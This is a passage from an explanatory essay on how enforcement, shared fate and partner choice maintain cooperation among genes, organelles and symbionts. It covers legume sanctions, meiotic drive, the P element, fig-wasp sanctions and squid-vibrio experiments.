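A host can restore the link between help and reward by giving more to the symbionts that help it. For example, a legume might have ten root nodules, each containing a different strain of nitrogen-fixing bacteria. A strain gives up 1 unit of growth to fix nitrogen, which the plant uses to make enough food for 3 units of growth in its nodules. If the plant spreads the food evenly, the strain gets back 0.3 units, a net loss of 0.7. If the plant sends all the food to the nodule that supplied the nitrogen, the strain has a net gain of 2.

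Relatedness across the whole plant is 0.1 in both cases, but in the second case the reward reaches a single nodule whose bacteria all belong to one strain. This is why sanctions can sustain cooperation among unrelated symbionts. West and colleagues graph this prediction. Helping falls steeply as relatedness falls if there are no sanctions, but stays high over almost the whole range if there are. The curves come from theory, not measurements.

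Sharp and Foster reach a similar result: cooperation evolves under a wide range of conditions when hosts can evolve control over their symbionts. Control lowers the host's fitness and does some harm to every symbiont, but it favours the more helpful strains. In their equation, a host with a control level of 1 treats a strain that invests 0.8 about 1.8 times as well as one that invests 0.2.

If symbionts reproduce about as often as their hosts, host control evolves only when relatedness among symbionts is fairly low, because a nearly uniform population gives the host little variation to select from. If symbionts reproduce much faster, control evolves at every level of relatedness, since each symbiont generation adds another round of selection. A long host lifespan therefore harms cooperation unless the host can control its symbionts, in which case it helps.

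Control breaks down if symbionts can fake whatever the host checks. Sharp and Foster tested this by letting the link between helping and the visible trait evolve. Symbionts soon stopped helping but kept the trait. Control no longer benefited the hosts, so they lost it, and cooperation collapsed. A host therefore has to check something that symbionts cannot easily change. For instance, one vertebrate immune receptor binds to a part of the bacterial flagellum, or swimming tail, that most bacteria can't alter without swimming badly.

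Oono, Muller and colleagues (2020) point out in *How do less‐expensive nitrogen alternatives affect legume sanctions on rhizobia?* that a host's sanctions must also respond to small differences if a strain can gain by holding back slightly. If a plant reacted only when a nodule fell more than 20% below its neighbours, strains could drop to 80% of full effort without losing any food. Once most strains had done so, the standard for comparison would be lower, and a new strain could hold back further.

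Success can also remove the benefit of control. In Sharp and Foster's model, if no new microbes arrive from outside, control makes every symbiont cooperative, and it then lowers a host's fitness without any benefit. Hosts evolve to stop exerting control, and cheating can return. Immigration and mutation prevent this by maintaining some poor partners, much as a small minority of cheats protects punishers in one of the models of punishment.

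### Punishment, or a plant looking after itself

In *Are Mutualisms Maintained by Host Sanctions or Partner Fidelity Feedback?*, Weyl, Frederickson and colleagues (2010) argued that a plant that stops feeding a poor nodule may only be cutting its losses, even though it appears to be punishing the nodule. They used the economic theory of employment contracts, which asks how an employer can get good work from employees whose effort it can't observe directly. They defined host sanctions as a costly response that hosts evolved to punish cheats. Under partner-fidelity feedback, a host invests in whichever of its parts give a good return, and a cheat suffers because it lives in a part that gives a poor one.

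Plants already withdraw resources from damaged shoots, flowers and roots. Frederickson told the Harvard Gazette (2010) that a plant would therefore respond to a cheating symbiont as it does to other setbacks, such as infertile soil, and would invest in a helpful one as it does in a new patch of sunlight.

In the coevolutionary model of Weyl and colleagues, costly punishment is unlikely to evolve from scratch. One obstacle is that a plant punishing at a loss bears all of that loss, while its neighbours also benefit from the better bacteria left in the soil. A plant that merely saves food doesn't face this second-order free-rider problem, because it gains from its own response even if no other plant does the same.

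The two explanations make different predictions about nitrogen-rich soil. If plants close nodules to save resources, they should do so whenever they can get nitrogen elsewhere using fewer resources, even if the nodules still work well. If they close nodules only to punish, they should spare the ones that work well. Weyl, Frederickson and colleagues (2011), in *Reply to Kiers et al*, say that plants do close nodules when the soil supplies enough nitrogen, even though the bacteria at first keep fixing nitrogen. This is good evidence that plants close nodules to save resources. It doesn't exclude punishment, because a plant could close all its nodules in rich soil and still close only the poor ones when nitrogen is scarce.

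Toby Kiers and three colleagues had objected, among other things, that many symbionts often share a host. If a cheat harmed the whole plant, honest strains would suffer too, and feedback would not favour them. Weyl and colleagues answered that plants are modular, so a plant can respond to one nodule or flower without changing how it treats the rest.

This answer is weaker when partners mix within a module. Yucca moths pollinate the plant's flowers and lay eggs in them, and the plant drops flowers that are too damaged. An honest moth can lose its offspring because a cheat used the same flower. Weyl and colleagues reply that dropping flowers still works against cheats if each cheat does enough damage to make the plant drop the flower, since honest moths escape whenever they don't share a flower with a cheat.

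Another objection concerned the definition of a sanction. Kiers and colleagues hold that a host need only distribute its resources efficiently to sanction poor partners, and that the harm to them can be a side effect. Jandér, Herre and Simms (2012) also call such responses sanctions and describe the harm to uncooperative symbionts as a by-product. Weyl and colleagues agree with Kiers and colleagues about what the host does, but call the process partner-fidelity feedback. Both camps therefore accept that a host can stop cheats by acting in its immediate interest, and much of their disagreement is about what to call this process.

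They also disagree about how to interpret the best-known legume experiment, in which Kiers and colleagues made bacteria "cheat" by removing nitrogen gas from the air around the roots. The experiment relies on the assumption that the plant can't sense the gas itself. Weyl and colleagues note that if the plant could, it might have been reacting to the nitrogen-poor air.

*Acknowledging selection at sub-organismal levels resolves controversy on pro-cooperation mechanisms* offers a way to distinguish partner choice from partner fidelity feedback. Partner choice requires that a cooperator can direct its help to other cooperators instead of cheats. A whole legume does this when it moves food between nodules. Within a single nodule, plant tissue and bacteria prosper or decline together, which looks like partner fidelity feedback. The same event can therefore count as partner choice for the plant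 and as partner fidelity feedback for one of its parts.

Why the response evolved still matters for how far enforcement explains cooperation. If plants close poor nodules only to save food, a standard example of enforcement does not meet the definition that Ågren and colleagues use, though cheats do just as badly. The argument also weakens the case that strangers need a dedicated system of punishment.

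Weyl and colleagues conclude that feedback can stabilise even partnerships with horizontal transmission. This is consistent with the example in the table, where the cheat gained because it shed twice as many cells as a helper. If a poorly served host feeds its bacteria so little that a cheat sheds no more cells than a helper, cheating brings no advantage at any value of *h*. A helper can therefore benefit from helping within its host's lifetime, not only through the host's offspring.

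### Boomsma's closed partnerships

Feedback and sanctions can both sustain cooperation between partners that remain separate organisms. Boomsma's theory, which Bourke summarises, addresses which partnerships can become a single organism. It says that major transitions arise only from closed groups, which no new genes enter after the founding pair has formed them. The founders must also commit to each other for life. They are a queen and her only mate in an insect colony, and the genomes of the host and the organelle in the eukaryotic cell.

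The theory dates the origin of the eukaryotic cell to the point when the host had fully enclosed the organelle and the two reproduced together. Boomsma holds that closure came before the transition and for independent reasons. A closed group would have little conflict to resolve at the start, so Boomsma gives policing only a later role. Boomsma puts open groups in a separate category and expects them never to give rise to a transition, however complex they become.

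Partners who can leave or take on replacements are open in this sense. Boomsma's theory predicts that they won't merge into one organism, but not that their cooperation will fail. AI agents whose owners can reassign them to other partners would also be open. West and colleagues reach a similar view of unions between species, which seem to require a restrictive way of forming groups, such as vertical transmission of a single strain.

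Bourke values the ideas of closure and lifetime commitment but objects that the theory doesn't fully specify how closure evolves. That gap is serious for the eukaryotic cell because sex can reopen a closed partnership, as in the model where fusing sex cells bring rival bacteria together. Bourke credits the inheritance of organelles from only one parent with resolving the conflict between organelle and nucleus. If this inheritance pattern evolved for that purpose, as the model suggests it could have, some partnerships stay closed only because one party keeps rivals out.

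Conflict can persist even in a genome, where all the genes depend on the same cell. Ågren and colleagues note that a little gene transfer between genomes allows selfish genes to spread even though they harm the cells that carry them. As in the protocell model, selection favors other genes that suppress the selfish ones, because they all depend on the same cell. On this view, lasting partnership and policing are less opposed than Boomsma's theory implies.

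### A common future or the freedom to switch

Partner fidelity requires each side's success to depend on the other's for long enough that helping leaves the helper better off. It works best when a host carries a single strain that cannot move to another host. Partner choice requires alternative partners and some way to tell good ones from bad. A change that strengthens one mechanism can therefore weaken the other. For example, when parents pass a single strain to their offspring, the strain's success depends on the host's, but the host has no other strains to choose from.

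The freedom to leave deters cheating only if cheats struggle to find new partners. Suppose two cooperating partners each earn 1 per round. A cheat earns 3 in one round, then its partner leaves and it earns nothing for *s* rounds while it looks for another. Its average is 3/(1 + *s*) per round, so cheating earns more than cooperating if the search takes fewer than two rounds. A cheat can keep finding new victims if potential partners are plentiful and know nothing of its past.

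A longer search for a new partner deters cheats but also reduces what their victims gain by leaving. If a victim earns 0.3 per round by staying with a cheat and needs seven rounds to find a cooperative partner, it gains by leaving only if more than ten rounds remain.

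## What held genomes, complex cells and symbioses together

In models, policing, shared fate and partner choice can each keep unrelated partners cooperating. Finding out which did so in nature means identifying who could have cheated in each alliance and what stopped them. The oldest of these alliances is the genome.

### Fair meiosis and the genes that break it

Most animals and plants carry two copies of each chromosome, one from each parent, and put only one into each egg or sperm. Zanders (2022) explains in *What can we learn from selfish loci that break Mendel's law?* that chance determines which copy of a gene an offspring gets. Meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, is fair when both copies have the same chance of being passed on. A gene that can't improve its odds against its counterpart can spread only by helping the whole organism leave more offspring. Frank compares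 this to the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", behind which people choose fair rules because they don't know what position they will hold.

A drive gene cheats by getting into more than half of the eggs or sperm. In fruit flies, a set of genes called *Segregation Distorter* does this by killing sperm that carry the other copy of the chromosome, if that copy has a certain target sequence. This makes the male less fertile, which harms the rest of his genes. Chang, Handler and colleagues examined 90 strains of flies to see why the driver remains rare (*Pervasive suppressors halt the spread of selfish Segregation Distorter*, 2025). Their survey pointed to widespread suppressor genes elsewhere in the genome, rather than to loss of the target sequence, which could also have protected the flies.

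The biologist Egbert Leigh wrote in 1977 that genes suppress drive "as if we had to do with a parliament of genes". A gene on another chromosome gets into half of the sperm with or without drive, so it gains nothing from drive but shares in the damage. If it mutates into a suppressor, fewer of the offspring that inherit it also inherit the harmful drive gene. Most genes are in this position, so Leigh expected them to prevail over drive genes.

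The majority has weaker reasons to act than a drive gene's neighbours on the same chromosome, however. Veller (2022), in *Mendel's First Law*, modelled a drive gene that gets into a fraction (1 + *δ*)/2 of a carrier's eggs and sperm, while individuals with two copies of it lose a fraction *s* of their fitness. Its frequency settles at *p* = *δ*/*s*. A new suppressor then survives its first, risky generations with a probability of about

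2*p*²(1 − *p*)*s* next to the drive gene's position, and 4*p*²(1 − *p*)*δs* on another chromosome.

If *δ* = 0.05, *s* = 0.1 and *p* is one half, the drive gene gets into 52.5% of a carrier's eggs and sperm. The two probabilities are then 2.5% for a suppressor next to the drive gene and 0.25% for one on another chromosome. If all chromosomes are equally long and never exchange pieces, suppressors will usually come from other chromosomes only in species with more than 11 pairs. With drive as strong as *δ* = 0.5, three pairs are enough. A cost of suppression further favours suppressors next to the drive gene. With *δ* = 0.05, a suppressor that lowered its carrier's fitness by 0.5% could still spread there but not on another chromosome. Leigh's majority is therefore most reliable against strong drive that genes can suppress at little cost.

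Scott and West (2019), in *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes*, studied genes that spread by distorting a trait, such as the ratio of sons to daughters. In their model, a suppressor spreads if it lowers fitness by less than the distortion does. In one example, suppression lowers an organism's fitness by 15% and a distortion of strength *k* lowers it by 0.9*k*^1.5. A distorter of strength 0.2 lowers fitness by about 8% and persists, while one of strength 0.4 lowers it by about 23% and disappears once a suppressor spreads. Stronger distorters get into more offspring, so selection among distorters tends to favour them, which makes suppression more likely.

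The same threshold applies to drive genes engineered to spread useful traits, such as a reduced ability to carry malaria, through wild mosquitoes. Ågren and colleagues note that suppressors of such genes arise easily, and that a drive gene is most likely to succeed if it hardly harms the mosquito. They also point out that some drive needs no policing, because once a gene that kills its rivals is on every copy of the chromosome, no rivals are left to kill.

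### The P element

Transposable elements are stretches of DNA that multiply within a genome, usually harming it. They make up about half of the human genome. In an asexual lineage, an element that harms its host declines along with the host's descendants. Sex lets such an element enter new lineages every generation, which is why *Selfish genetic elements* states as a rule that these elements need sex and outbreeding to spread. So although all the genes in a genome live or die together, this shared fate protects the genome much less than one might expect.

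The best-documented case is the P element, which entered the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* from a distant relative, *D. willistoni*. According to *Genetic exchange in eukaryotes through horizontal transfer*, the element's sequence differs by a single DNA letter between the two species, although they separated about 54 million years ago. Strains of *D. melanogaster* collected before 1950 have no trace of it, but *The Intricate Evolutionary Balance between Transposable Elements and Their Host* reports that every wild fly of the species caught after 1980 carries it.

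Biologists noticed the element in the 1970s because males that carried it had abnormal and often sterile offspring with females that lacked it, a condition called hybrid dysgenesis. Flies that carry the element can silence it with small RNA molecules, which a mother passes on in her eggs. Ågren and colleagues report that American populations evolved this defence in less than 40 years.

The element then invaded a second species, *D. simulans*, which had none before 1998. Hill, Schlötterer and Betancourt (2016), in *Hybrid Dysgenesis in Drosophila simulans Associated with a Rapid Invasion*, searched for it in 631 strains collected on three continents over 27 years. *The P element invaded rapidly and caused hybrid dysgenesis in natural populations* reports that the earliest of these strains with the element came from Portugal in 2006, followed by strains from north-eastern America in 2008 and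 from other parts of Africa and America by 2014. About 20% of the 181 strains that Hill and colleagues crossed with others caused dysgenesis, and some strains were already resistant.

*On the origin of the P-element invasion in Drosophila simulans* (Wierzbicki, Pianezza and colleagues, 2025) describes this as part of a longer cycle. An element invades, the host silences it, and its copies slowly decay through mutation unless one of them escapes into another species. On this account, even successful silencing doesn't end the problem, because it removes the element from only one host at a time.

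The P element is strong evidence that suppression can evolve quickly, since biologists have flies from before and after the invasion. How the suppression works is less certain. *Levels of P-element-induced hybrid dysgenesis in Drosophila simulans* (Paulouskaya, Romero-Soriano and colleagues, 2022) found that the amount of dysgenesis did not follow the amount of silencing RNA. Suppression may also fail. *Experimentally evolving Drosophila erecta populations may fail to establish an effective piRNA-based host defence* reports that when researchers introduced the element into a third species, some populations seem not to have built up an effective defence. The alpine plant *Arabis alpina* appears to have lost much of its control over a related class of elements, and it now has more DNA derived from transposable elements than some of its relatives have DNA in total.

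### Mitochondria from one parent

When sex cells fuse, they bring together mitochondria from two parents. In a model by Ågren and colleagues, this mixing allowed killer strains of mitochondria to spread and favoured nuclear genes that destroy one parent's mitochondria in advance. Most species do inherit their mitochondria from only one parent. The same is true of chloroplasts, which descend from bacteria and carry out photosynthesis in plants and algae.

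Frank's 2003 review discusses an objection to this explanation from the geneticist Rolf Hoekstra. If a host keeps its symbionts unmixed, they will evolve to be less selfish, but only over many generations. The first host to stop the mixing gains nothing from it, so selection does not favor its gene for doing so. The objection no longer applies if mixing does immediate harm, for example if it lets in parasites or if symbionts compete harder when they meet a different strain. The killer strains in the model do such harm because they damage the cell in which they meet. It is unknown whether early mitochondria behaved like this.

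In the single-celled alga *Chlamydomonas reinhardtii*, the two mating types produce sex cells of the same size, and both contribute mitochondria and chloroplasts when the cells fuse. The offspring keep the mitochondria of the "minus" type and the chloroplasts of the "plus" type, and eliminate the others at different times and by different means. Ågren and colleagues suggest that each organelle may have become selfish separately, and that its suppression evolved in response. This would explain why the alga has two arrangements instead of one, but the pattern doesn't rule out other reasons for discarding one parent's set of each organelle.

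Organelles also became less able to act on their own as many of their genes moved to the nucleus. The mitochondria of most animals have only a dozen or so genes, while nearly one in five nuclear genes in the plant *Arabidopsis thaliana* came from chloroplasts. A gene in the nucleus passes through both sons and daughters, and it no longer gains if one strain of organelle outgrows another. Ågren and colleagues think the small mitochondrial genome may be why animals have few serious conflicts of this kind. But the loss of genes need not be a form of enforcement. West and colleagues point out that small, asexual populations of symbionts lose mildly useful genes by chance, after which the host may take over their functions. This leaves the symbiont with less power to cheat, even if no gene spread because it reduced that power.

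### Male sterility and the genes that restore fertility

One-parent inheritance settled one conflict and created another, because mitochondria that pass only through mothers gain nothing from pollen.

If a plant produces 100 seeds and its pollen fathers another 100 on other plants, a mitochondrial gene gets into only the 100 seeds the plant produces itself. A nuclear gene that the plant carries in one copy gets into half of all 200, which is also 100. If a mitochondrial mutation stops the plant from making pollen, and the saved resources go into ten more seeds, the mitochondrial gene gets into 110 seeds and the nuclear gene into only 55. Selection therefore favours the mitochondrial mutation, but it favours even more strongly any nuclear gene that restores the pollen.

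Plants have such nuclear genes, called restorers. In the monkeyflower *Mimulus guttatus*, male-sterile plants are rare in nature. But when biologists cross the species with its close relative *M. nasutus*, some of the second-generation hybrids have deformed anthers and no pollen. *M. guttatus* already carried the sterility gene, and these hybrids inherited it without the restorer.

The restorer meets the definition of enforcement better than most examples because it undoes a specific act of cheating and the nuclear gene benefits directly. Lasting partnership was not enough to prevent this cheating, since the mitochondria still gained by disabling half of the plant's reproduction.

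### *Wolbachia*, *Buchnera* and the route between hosts

*Wolbachia* bacteria live inside the cells of many insects and pass from mother to offspring in the egg. Sons don't pass the bacteria on, so a strain can benefit from killing them if their sisters do better as a result. This qualifies West and colleagues' argument that clonal symbionts with this kind of transmission have no conflict with their host because they can spread only by helping it reproduce. In the great eggfly butterfly, *Hypolimnas bolina*, male-killing can reduce males to a few per cent of the population. A nuclear gene that keeps males alive has since spread within a few generations.

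In aphids, *Buchnera* bacteria also pass from mother to offspring, but the partnership seems to have little conflict, probably in part because the *Buchnera* inside one aphid are closely related. The aphids can't survive without the bacteria, and West and colleagues count the pair among the unions that may have completed a major transition. Together the two cases suggest that a symbiont inherited through the host gains nothing by harming daughters, while whether it harms sons depends on what it can do and what it would gain.

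The wider pattern supports shared fate as an explanation. Across a range of bacterial lineages, the change from parasite to mutualist is associated with the loss of horizontal transmission. West and colleagues also note that sanctions seem more common where symbionts arrive from outside, as in plant roots, pollination and the light organs of squid. One would expect this if partners that are inherited together have fewer conflicts of interest.

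However, hosts may have helped close off the outside route. Frank cites Paul Buchner's survey of insect symbioses, which describes host lineages that progressively confined transmission to a smaller group of symbionts from one place in the body. Symbionts outside that group can't reach the eggs, so they can spread their genes only by helping the host, and with it their relatives in the group. When the host picks the group early and at random, symbionts also gain little by competing for a place in it. Vertical transmission then looks more like a product of policing than an alternative to it.

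Leafcutter ants show how hard it is to tell enforcement from behaviour that spread because of its immediate benefit. Each colony grows a single strain of fungus for food and passes it on to new colonies. In an experiment that Frank describes, Bot and colleagues gave groups of ants fungus from their own colony or from another. The ants always tended their own and chewed up some of the foreign fungus. Ågren and colleagues interpret this weeding as enforcement. West and colleagues say that it benefits the ants immediately, because incompatible strains make the garden less productive, and that the closer alignment between ants and fungus over evolutionary time is a by-product. Both accounts fit the behaviour but differ on which effect caused it to spread.

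### How the two camps read this record

West and colleagues judge that the repression of competition played a limited role in transitions within species, because clonal and monogamous groups had little competition to repress. They add that selection would often favour only partial policing, which is not enough for a transition, but they make an exception for ants, bees and wasps. They call the role of repression in unions between species "less clear".

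Ågren and colleagues call enforcement central to cooperation, above all between unrelated partners, though they don't claim that it is always the most important mechanism. They argue that suppression of cheats occurs at every level from genomes to partnerships between species, whereas relatedness can explain cooperation only among kin, and shared inheritance only in some symbioses.

That claim depends on a broad definition of enforcement, to which Engelhardt and Taborsky (2020) objected in *Broad definitions of enforcement are unhelpful for understanding evolutionary mechanisms of cooperation*. In their reply, Ågren, Davies and Foster say that the two critics accept the central role of enforcement but object that the term departs from ordinary usage, in which enforcement involves force, and that it fails to separate harming a partner from helping one.

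Ågren and colleagues answer that they defined the term mathematically, and that the critics' everyday definition would also cover predators and parasites. On the second point, they give the example of a host that would benefit from more of a helpful microbe in its gut. The host can feed the helpful strain or poison the others, and either may have the same effect on how the microbes evolve. This is a good reply about the microbes, but the two methods can differ greatly for the host, since poison uses up resources and a smaller ration saves them. Whether enforcement evolves in the first place depends on these effects on the host. It is therefore safer to claim that enforcement is central than that punishment is, and the record of genomes and symbioses supports only the first claim.

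Bourke argues that conflict mattered even in the fraternal transitions, where West and colleagues see the least of it. Bourke agrees that the first multicellular bodies had no conflict because their cells were clones. But this also depended on earlier transitions, which had already brought transposable elements, drive genes and competing organelles under control. An account that starts with the first body assumes this earlier policing without explaining it.

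Bourke finds that insect societies, which began as families, had conflict from the start. A worker who replaced her mother as queen would exchange siblings for offspring, and since she is related by ½ to both, she would be indifferent. Her mother would exchange offspring (½) for grandchildren (¼), and the other workers would exchange siblings (½) for nieces and nephews (¼ or ⅜), so they would all lose. In a small colony, where a queen may die soon and a worker has few competitors, selection could favour workers that keep the ability to mate and take over. Lifelong monogamy removes the conflict over whether to help, but not the conflict over replacing the queen. The calculation doesn't show that replacement was common in the first colonies, and Boomsma's theory of closed groups rules it out. Bourke replies that nobody has established that these groups were closed from the beginning.

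### Origin and maintenance

Much of the disagreement shrinks when we separate how an alliance formed from what kept it going. Most of the documented enforcement could have arisen only after the alliance it protects.

| Alliance | Who can cheat, and how | What limits it | When this could have arisen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genes on paired chromosomes | Drive genes, by destroying rival sperm | Suppressor genes | After the origin of sex |
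| Genes in one genome | Transposable elements, by multiplying | Silencing by small RNAs | After each new invasion |
| Nucleus and organelles | Organelle strains, by killing rivals in the fused cell | Inheritance from one parent | Once cells with organelles had sex |
| Plant and mitochondria | Mitochondrial genes, by preventing pollen | Restorer genes | After one-parent inheritance |
| Insect and *Wolbachia* | Bacteria, by killing sons | Nuclear genes that keep sons alive | After infection |
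| Aphid and *Buchnera* | Rival strains, by outgrowing helpful ones | Transmission from mother to offspring | Possibly as the union formed |

The P element, for example, entered a genome that was already very old, so the flies' defence can't explain why genes first joined into genomes. Restorer genes likewise aren't evidence of how a host and a bacterium first came to live together. The case that enforcement mattered at the beginning of these transitions rests mainly on models, such as the one of molecules in a primitive cell. Somewhat more evidence supports a role for shared fate, because biologists can compare living symbioses at different stages.

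How large a part repression played also depends on where a transition ends. West and colleagues accept that bees, ants and wasps met the condition of negligible conflict only through an extra step, worker policing. The complex cell may have needed a similar step. If mitochondria from two parents would have come into conflict, the cell met the condition only once something prevented it. By West and colleagues' definition, one-parent inheritance, which prevents this conflict, could then be part of the transition and not its aftermath, which would give repression a larger part than they suggest.

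Scott and West's model narrows the gap from the other side, since Stuart West also led the 2015 review. In the model, suppressors keep organisms well adapted in spite of selfish genes. The two views are consistent, because an alliance can form where there is little to police and later depend on policing to survive. On the present evidence, shared transmission better explains how unlike partners became inseparable, and enforcement better explains why genomes and complex cells didn't fall apart afterwards.

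### Why working enforcement is hard to see

When a restorer gene works, the flowers look normal and show no sign of conflict. Cheats and suppressors usually occur together, so crosses within a population reveal neither. Biologists detect them by crossing populations that have evolved apart, as with the monkeyflowers, or when an element invades a population that has no defence. The conflict may also be visible only briefly. The butterflies overcame male killing in only a few generations, and afterwards the population would have looked like an ordinary mixture of males and females.

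For this reason, the peaceful look of an old partnership is weak evidence about whether it depends on policing. Taken too far, though, this reasoning would let anyone explain the absence of conflict by enforcement that nobody has found. In *Buchnera*, no one has shown a suppressor holding down a hidden cheat, and until someone does, the simpler account is that there is little to suppress. Ågren and colleagues acknowledge a related bias in their survey, which could include only systems where somebody had looked for enforcement.

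Ågren and colleagues cite two sets of related species, one of social insects and one of figs with their pollinating wasps, in which stronger enforcement goes with more cooperation. These comparisons are better evidence than a single case, but it is hard to tell from them whether enforcement produced the cooperation or whether a third feature, such as colony size, affected both.

The link between mutualism and the loss of horizontal transmission has the same weakness. Bacteria may have become helpful because they could no longer change hosts, helpful bacteria may have lost the ability to live outside a host, or hosts may have shut out newcomers. Each would leave the same pattern today. Similarly, sanctions may be common in partnerships that form afresh each generation because these have the most conflict, but this wouldn't show that sanctions were useless in the ancestors of partnerships that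 are now inherited.

Biologists lack the cases they would need for some comparisons. All living species with equal-sized sex cells appear to inherit their organelles from one parent, so no one can check how such species fare when organelles come from both. Okasha, in *The Major Transitions in Evolution*, cites an estimate that multicellular life arose at least sixteen times, so biologists can compare those origins, but the union that produced mitochondria seems to have succeeded only once. Bourke adds that the lineages that would show what happens when nothing restrains conflict may have died out.

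Okasha also warns against assuming that every transition was fundamentally a problem of cheating. Some biologists, for instance, have called any substance that microbes release a "public good" without checking whether making it reduced the producer's fitness or whether it helped others. A general theory of cheating and policing may be true of the first complex cell but still not explain what we most want to know, such as how the bacterium got inside and what each partner gained in the first generations.

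## Experiments that add or remove sanctions in organisms and people

Researchers can experiment on living alliances, but not on the first complex cell. They can make a partner cheat or remove the means of punishing it. Biologists who study symbioses have mostly made partners cheat, because stopping a bacterium from working is easier than stopping a plant from responding. Economists can do either, because they set the rules of the games that people play.

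### Soybeans with idle bacteria

In 2003, Toby Kiers and three co-workers published the soybean experiment that they and Weyl's group later disagreed about. They replaced the nitrogen around the roots with argon, which they estimated cut nitrogen fixation to about 1% of its normal rate. The bacteria belonged to a cooperative strain but could now supply almost no nitrogen. The team applied this treatment to whole plants, to half of a plant's roots and to single nodules, and compared each with roots or nodules in ordinary air.

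Idleness cut the bacteria's reproduction by about half at all three scales. Fixing nitrogen takes energy, so idle bacteria should have multiplied faster if the plant had not responded. About twice as many working bacteria as idle ones also escaped into the surrounding sand or water, from which they could infect another plant. The plant responded partly by restricting oxygen. Within 48 hours, idle nodules let in less oxygen than working ones. A shortage of sugar did not seem to be limiting them.

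The idle bacteria probably did not lack nitrogen for their own growth, since the team calculated that even 1% of normal fixation would have let them quadruple during the ten-day single-nodule experiment. Weyl and colleagues raised a different concern, that the plant may sense nitrogen gas directly. In *Inhibition of rhizobial cheaters by the host Medicago truncatula*, Chen, Raisin and colleagues (2025) simulated cheating in a relative of alfalfa in three ways, using argon, rich fertiliser, and mutant bacteria without a working nitrogen-fixing enzyme. The mutants fail to fix nitrogen even in ordinary air, so a plant that inhibits them can't be reacting to missing nitrogen gas. The plant activated defences as well as shutting down symbiotic functions. This looks like more than saving food, although the defences may have evolved against disease rather than cheats.

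Oono and colleagues pointed out that strains could cheat by holding back a little instead of contributing nothing. *Measured sanctions* (Kiers, Rousseau and Denison, 2006) reported that legumes detect differences in how much strains cooperate and punish them accordingly. Slight cheating therefore benefits a strain less, provided the strain is alone in its nodule.

Sanctions may often fail to single out cheats when strains share a nodule. Each nodule in the soybean experiment held only one strain. In *Applying Reversible Mutations of Nodulation and Nitrogen-Fixation Genes to Study Social Cheating*, experimenters gave legumes a mixture of normal bacteria and mutants that could not fix nitrogen. About 40% of the nodules contained both, and in these the mutants outcompeted the normal strain. Underwood, Jorrin and colleagues (2026), in *Pea plants conditionally sanction less effectively fixing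 rhizobia*, found that peas sanction whole nodules, not single cells. Cheats can therefore partly avoid sanctions by sharing a nodule with more helpful bacteria, as Jandér and colleagues explain.

How well sanctions work in a field therefore depends on how many nodules are mixed. *Determinants of Host Range Specificity in Legume-Rhizobia Symbiosis* considers mixed nodules likely in natural soil, and calls it "less clear" whether plants actively penalise poor nodules. The soybean experiment shows that a plant can stop a strain from benefiting by cheating when it occupies a nodule alone, but this protection can fail when strains share a nodule.

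### Figs and wasps without pollen

A fig is a closed cluster of flowers. A female wasp enters it, lays eggs in some of the flowers, pollinates others and dies inside. Each flower can then produce either a seed or a young wasp. In some fig species the wasps pollinate passively, because so much pollen sticks to them as they leave the fig where they hatched. In others they must gather pollen into pockets on their bodies and later place it on the flowers, which takes 2–5% of their time in the fig. These wasps can cheat by not pollinating.

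Jandér and Herre (2010), in *Host sanctions and pollinator cheating in the fig tree–fig wasp mutualism*, studied four actively and two passively pollinated fig species near the Panama Canal. To produce wasps without pollen, they opened nearly ripe figs and removed the male flowers before the female wasps emerged. They put one wasp, with or without pollen, into each fig and counted how many figs the tree dropped and how many young wasps came out of the rest.

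In *Ficus citrifolia*, unpollinated figs were 2.8% as likely to ripen as pollinated ones, and those that ripened produced 4.9% as many wasps. Together, these effects gave a wasp without pollen 0.14% of the normal number of offspring. In *F. popenoei*, a wasp without pollen had 67% of the normal number. In the passively pollinated species, arriving without pollen made no detectable difference. Jandér and Herre also caught wild wasps and checked them for pollen.

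| Fig species | Offspring a lone wasp loses by bringing no pollen | Wild wasps without pollen |
|---|---|---|
| *F. citrifolia* | 99.9% | 0.3% |
| *F. nymphaefolia* | 84% | 0.3% |
| *F. obtusifolia* | 56% | 1% |
| *F. popenoei* | 33% | 5% |
| Two passively pollinated species | None detected | None of 2,151 |

Among the actively pollinated species, cheats were rarest where sanctions were strongest. The correlation is almost perfect (−0.996 on a logarithmic scale), but it is based on four species.

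How often wasps share a fig may also matter. In *F. popenoei*, only about 7% of wasps are alone in their fig, compared with 52% in *F. citrifolia*. Suppose a cheat escapes all sanctions whenever another wasp pollinates the fig they share. Its average loss would then be 33% × 0.07, or about 2%, in *F. popenoei*, and about 52% in *F. citrifolia*. The time saved by not pollinating might make up for a 2% loss. This calculation is rough, since trees may also sanction individual flowers. Jandér and Herre found no significant link between solitary wasps and cheating across the four species, and they didn't know whether pollen-free wasps inherit the trait. If they don't, sanctions can't breed it out.

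*Discriminative host sanctions in a fig-wasp mutualism* (2014) reports that in unpollinated figs of another species, *F. racemosa*, sanctions fall selectively on female wasp offspring. A cheating wasp therefore gains less by adjusting its ratio of daughters to sons.

### Squid and bacteria that don't glow

The bobtail squid picks up its luminous bacteria from the sea, so it cannot rely on shared inheritance. In *Features governing symbiont persistence in the squid–vibrio association*, Koch, Miyashiro and colleagues (2013) infected young squid with either normal bacteria or mutants that lacked the genes for making light, and raised the animals for four weeks. Both strains colonized the squid equally well on the first day. The glowing population then grew a hundredfold, to about 10 million cells per squid, while the dark population fell to 10% of its original size in a week and to less than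 0.1% in four. The two strains grew equally fast in culture, so the mutation had not simply weakened the dark bacteria.

Mixing the strains did not protect the dark bacteria. After 15 days, fewer than ten dark cells remained in a squid alongside about 1.5 million glowing ones. The light organ has six chambers, and Koch and colleagues expected about one of them to contain both strains. If the squid restricted growth only in chambers with no glowing cells, the dark cells in the mixed chamber should have survived and made up about 8% of the total. Their near-disappearance suggests that the mechanism acts on individual cells, which would make it more precise than the sanctions in peas.

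Nobody has established what that mechanism is. *Getting the Message Out* explains that squid release 75–95% of the contents of the light organ every dawn, whether or not it contains bacteria, although people often describe them as expelling bacteria that don't glow. *Nocturnal Acidification* reports that increased death did not explain the dark bacteria's decline, and that squid released similar numbers of both strains. Slower regrowth after each dawn would be enough to cause the decline. A population that recovered to only 78% of its previous size each day would shrink to 0.1% of its original size in 28 days.

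Koch and colleagues suggest that the squid may perceive the light, or that conditions in the organ may harm cells that don't produce it. In the second case, the squid would not need to detect cheaters, and the harm would count as enforcement if the conditions evolved partly to make cheating disadvantageous.

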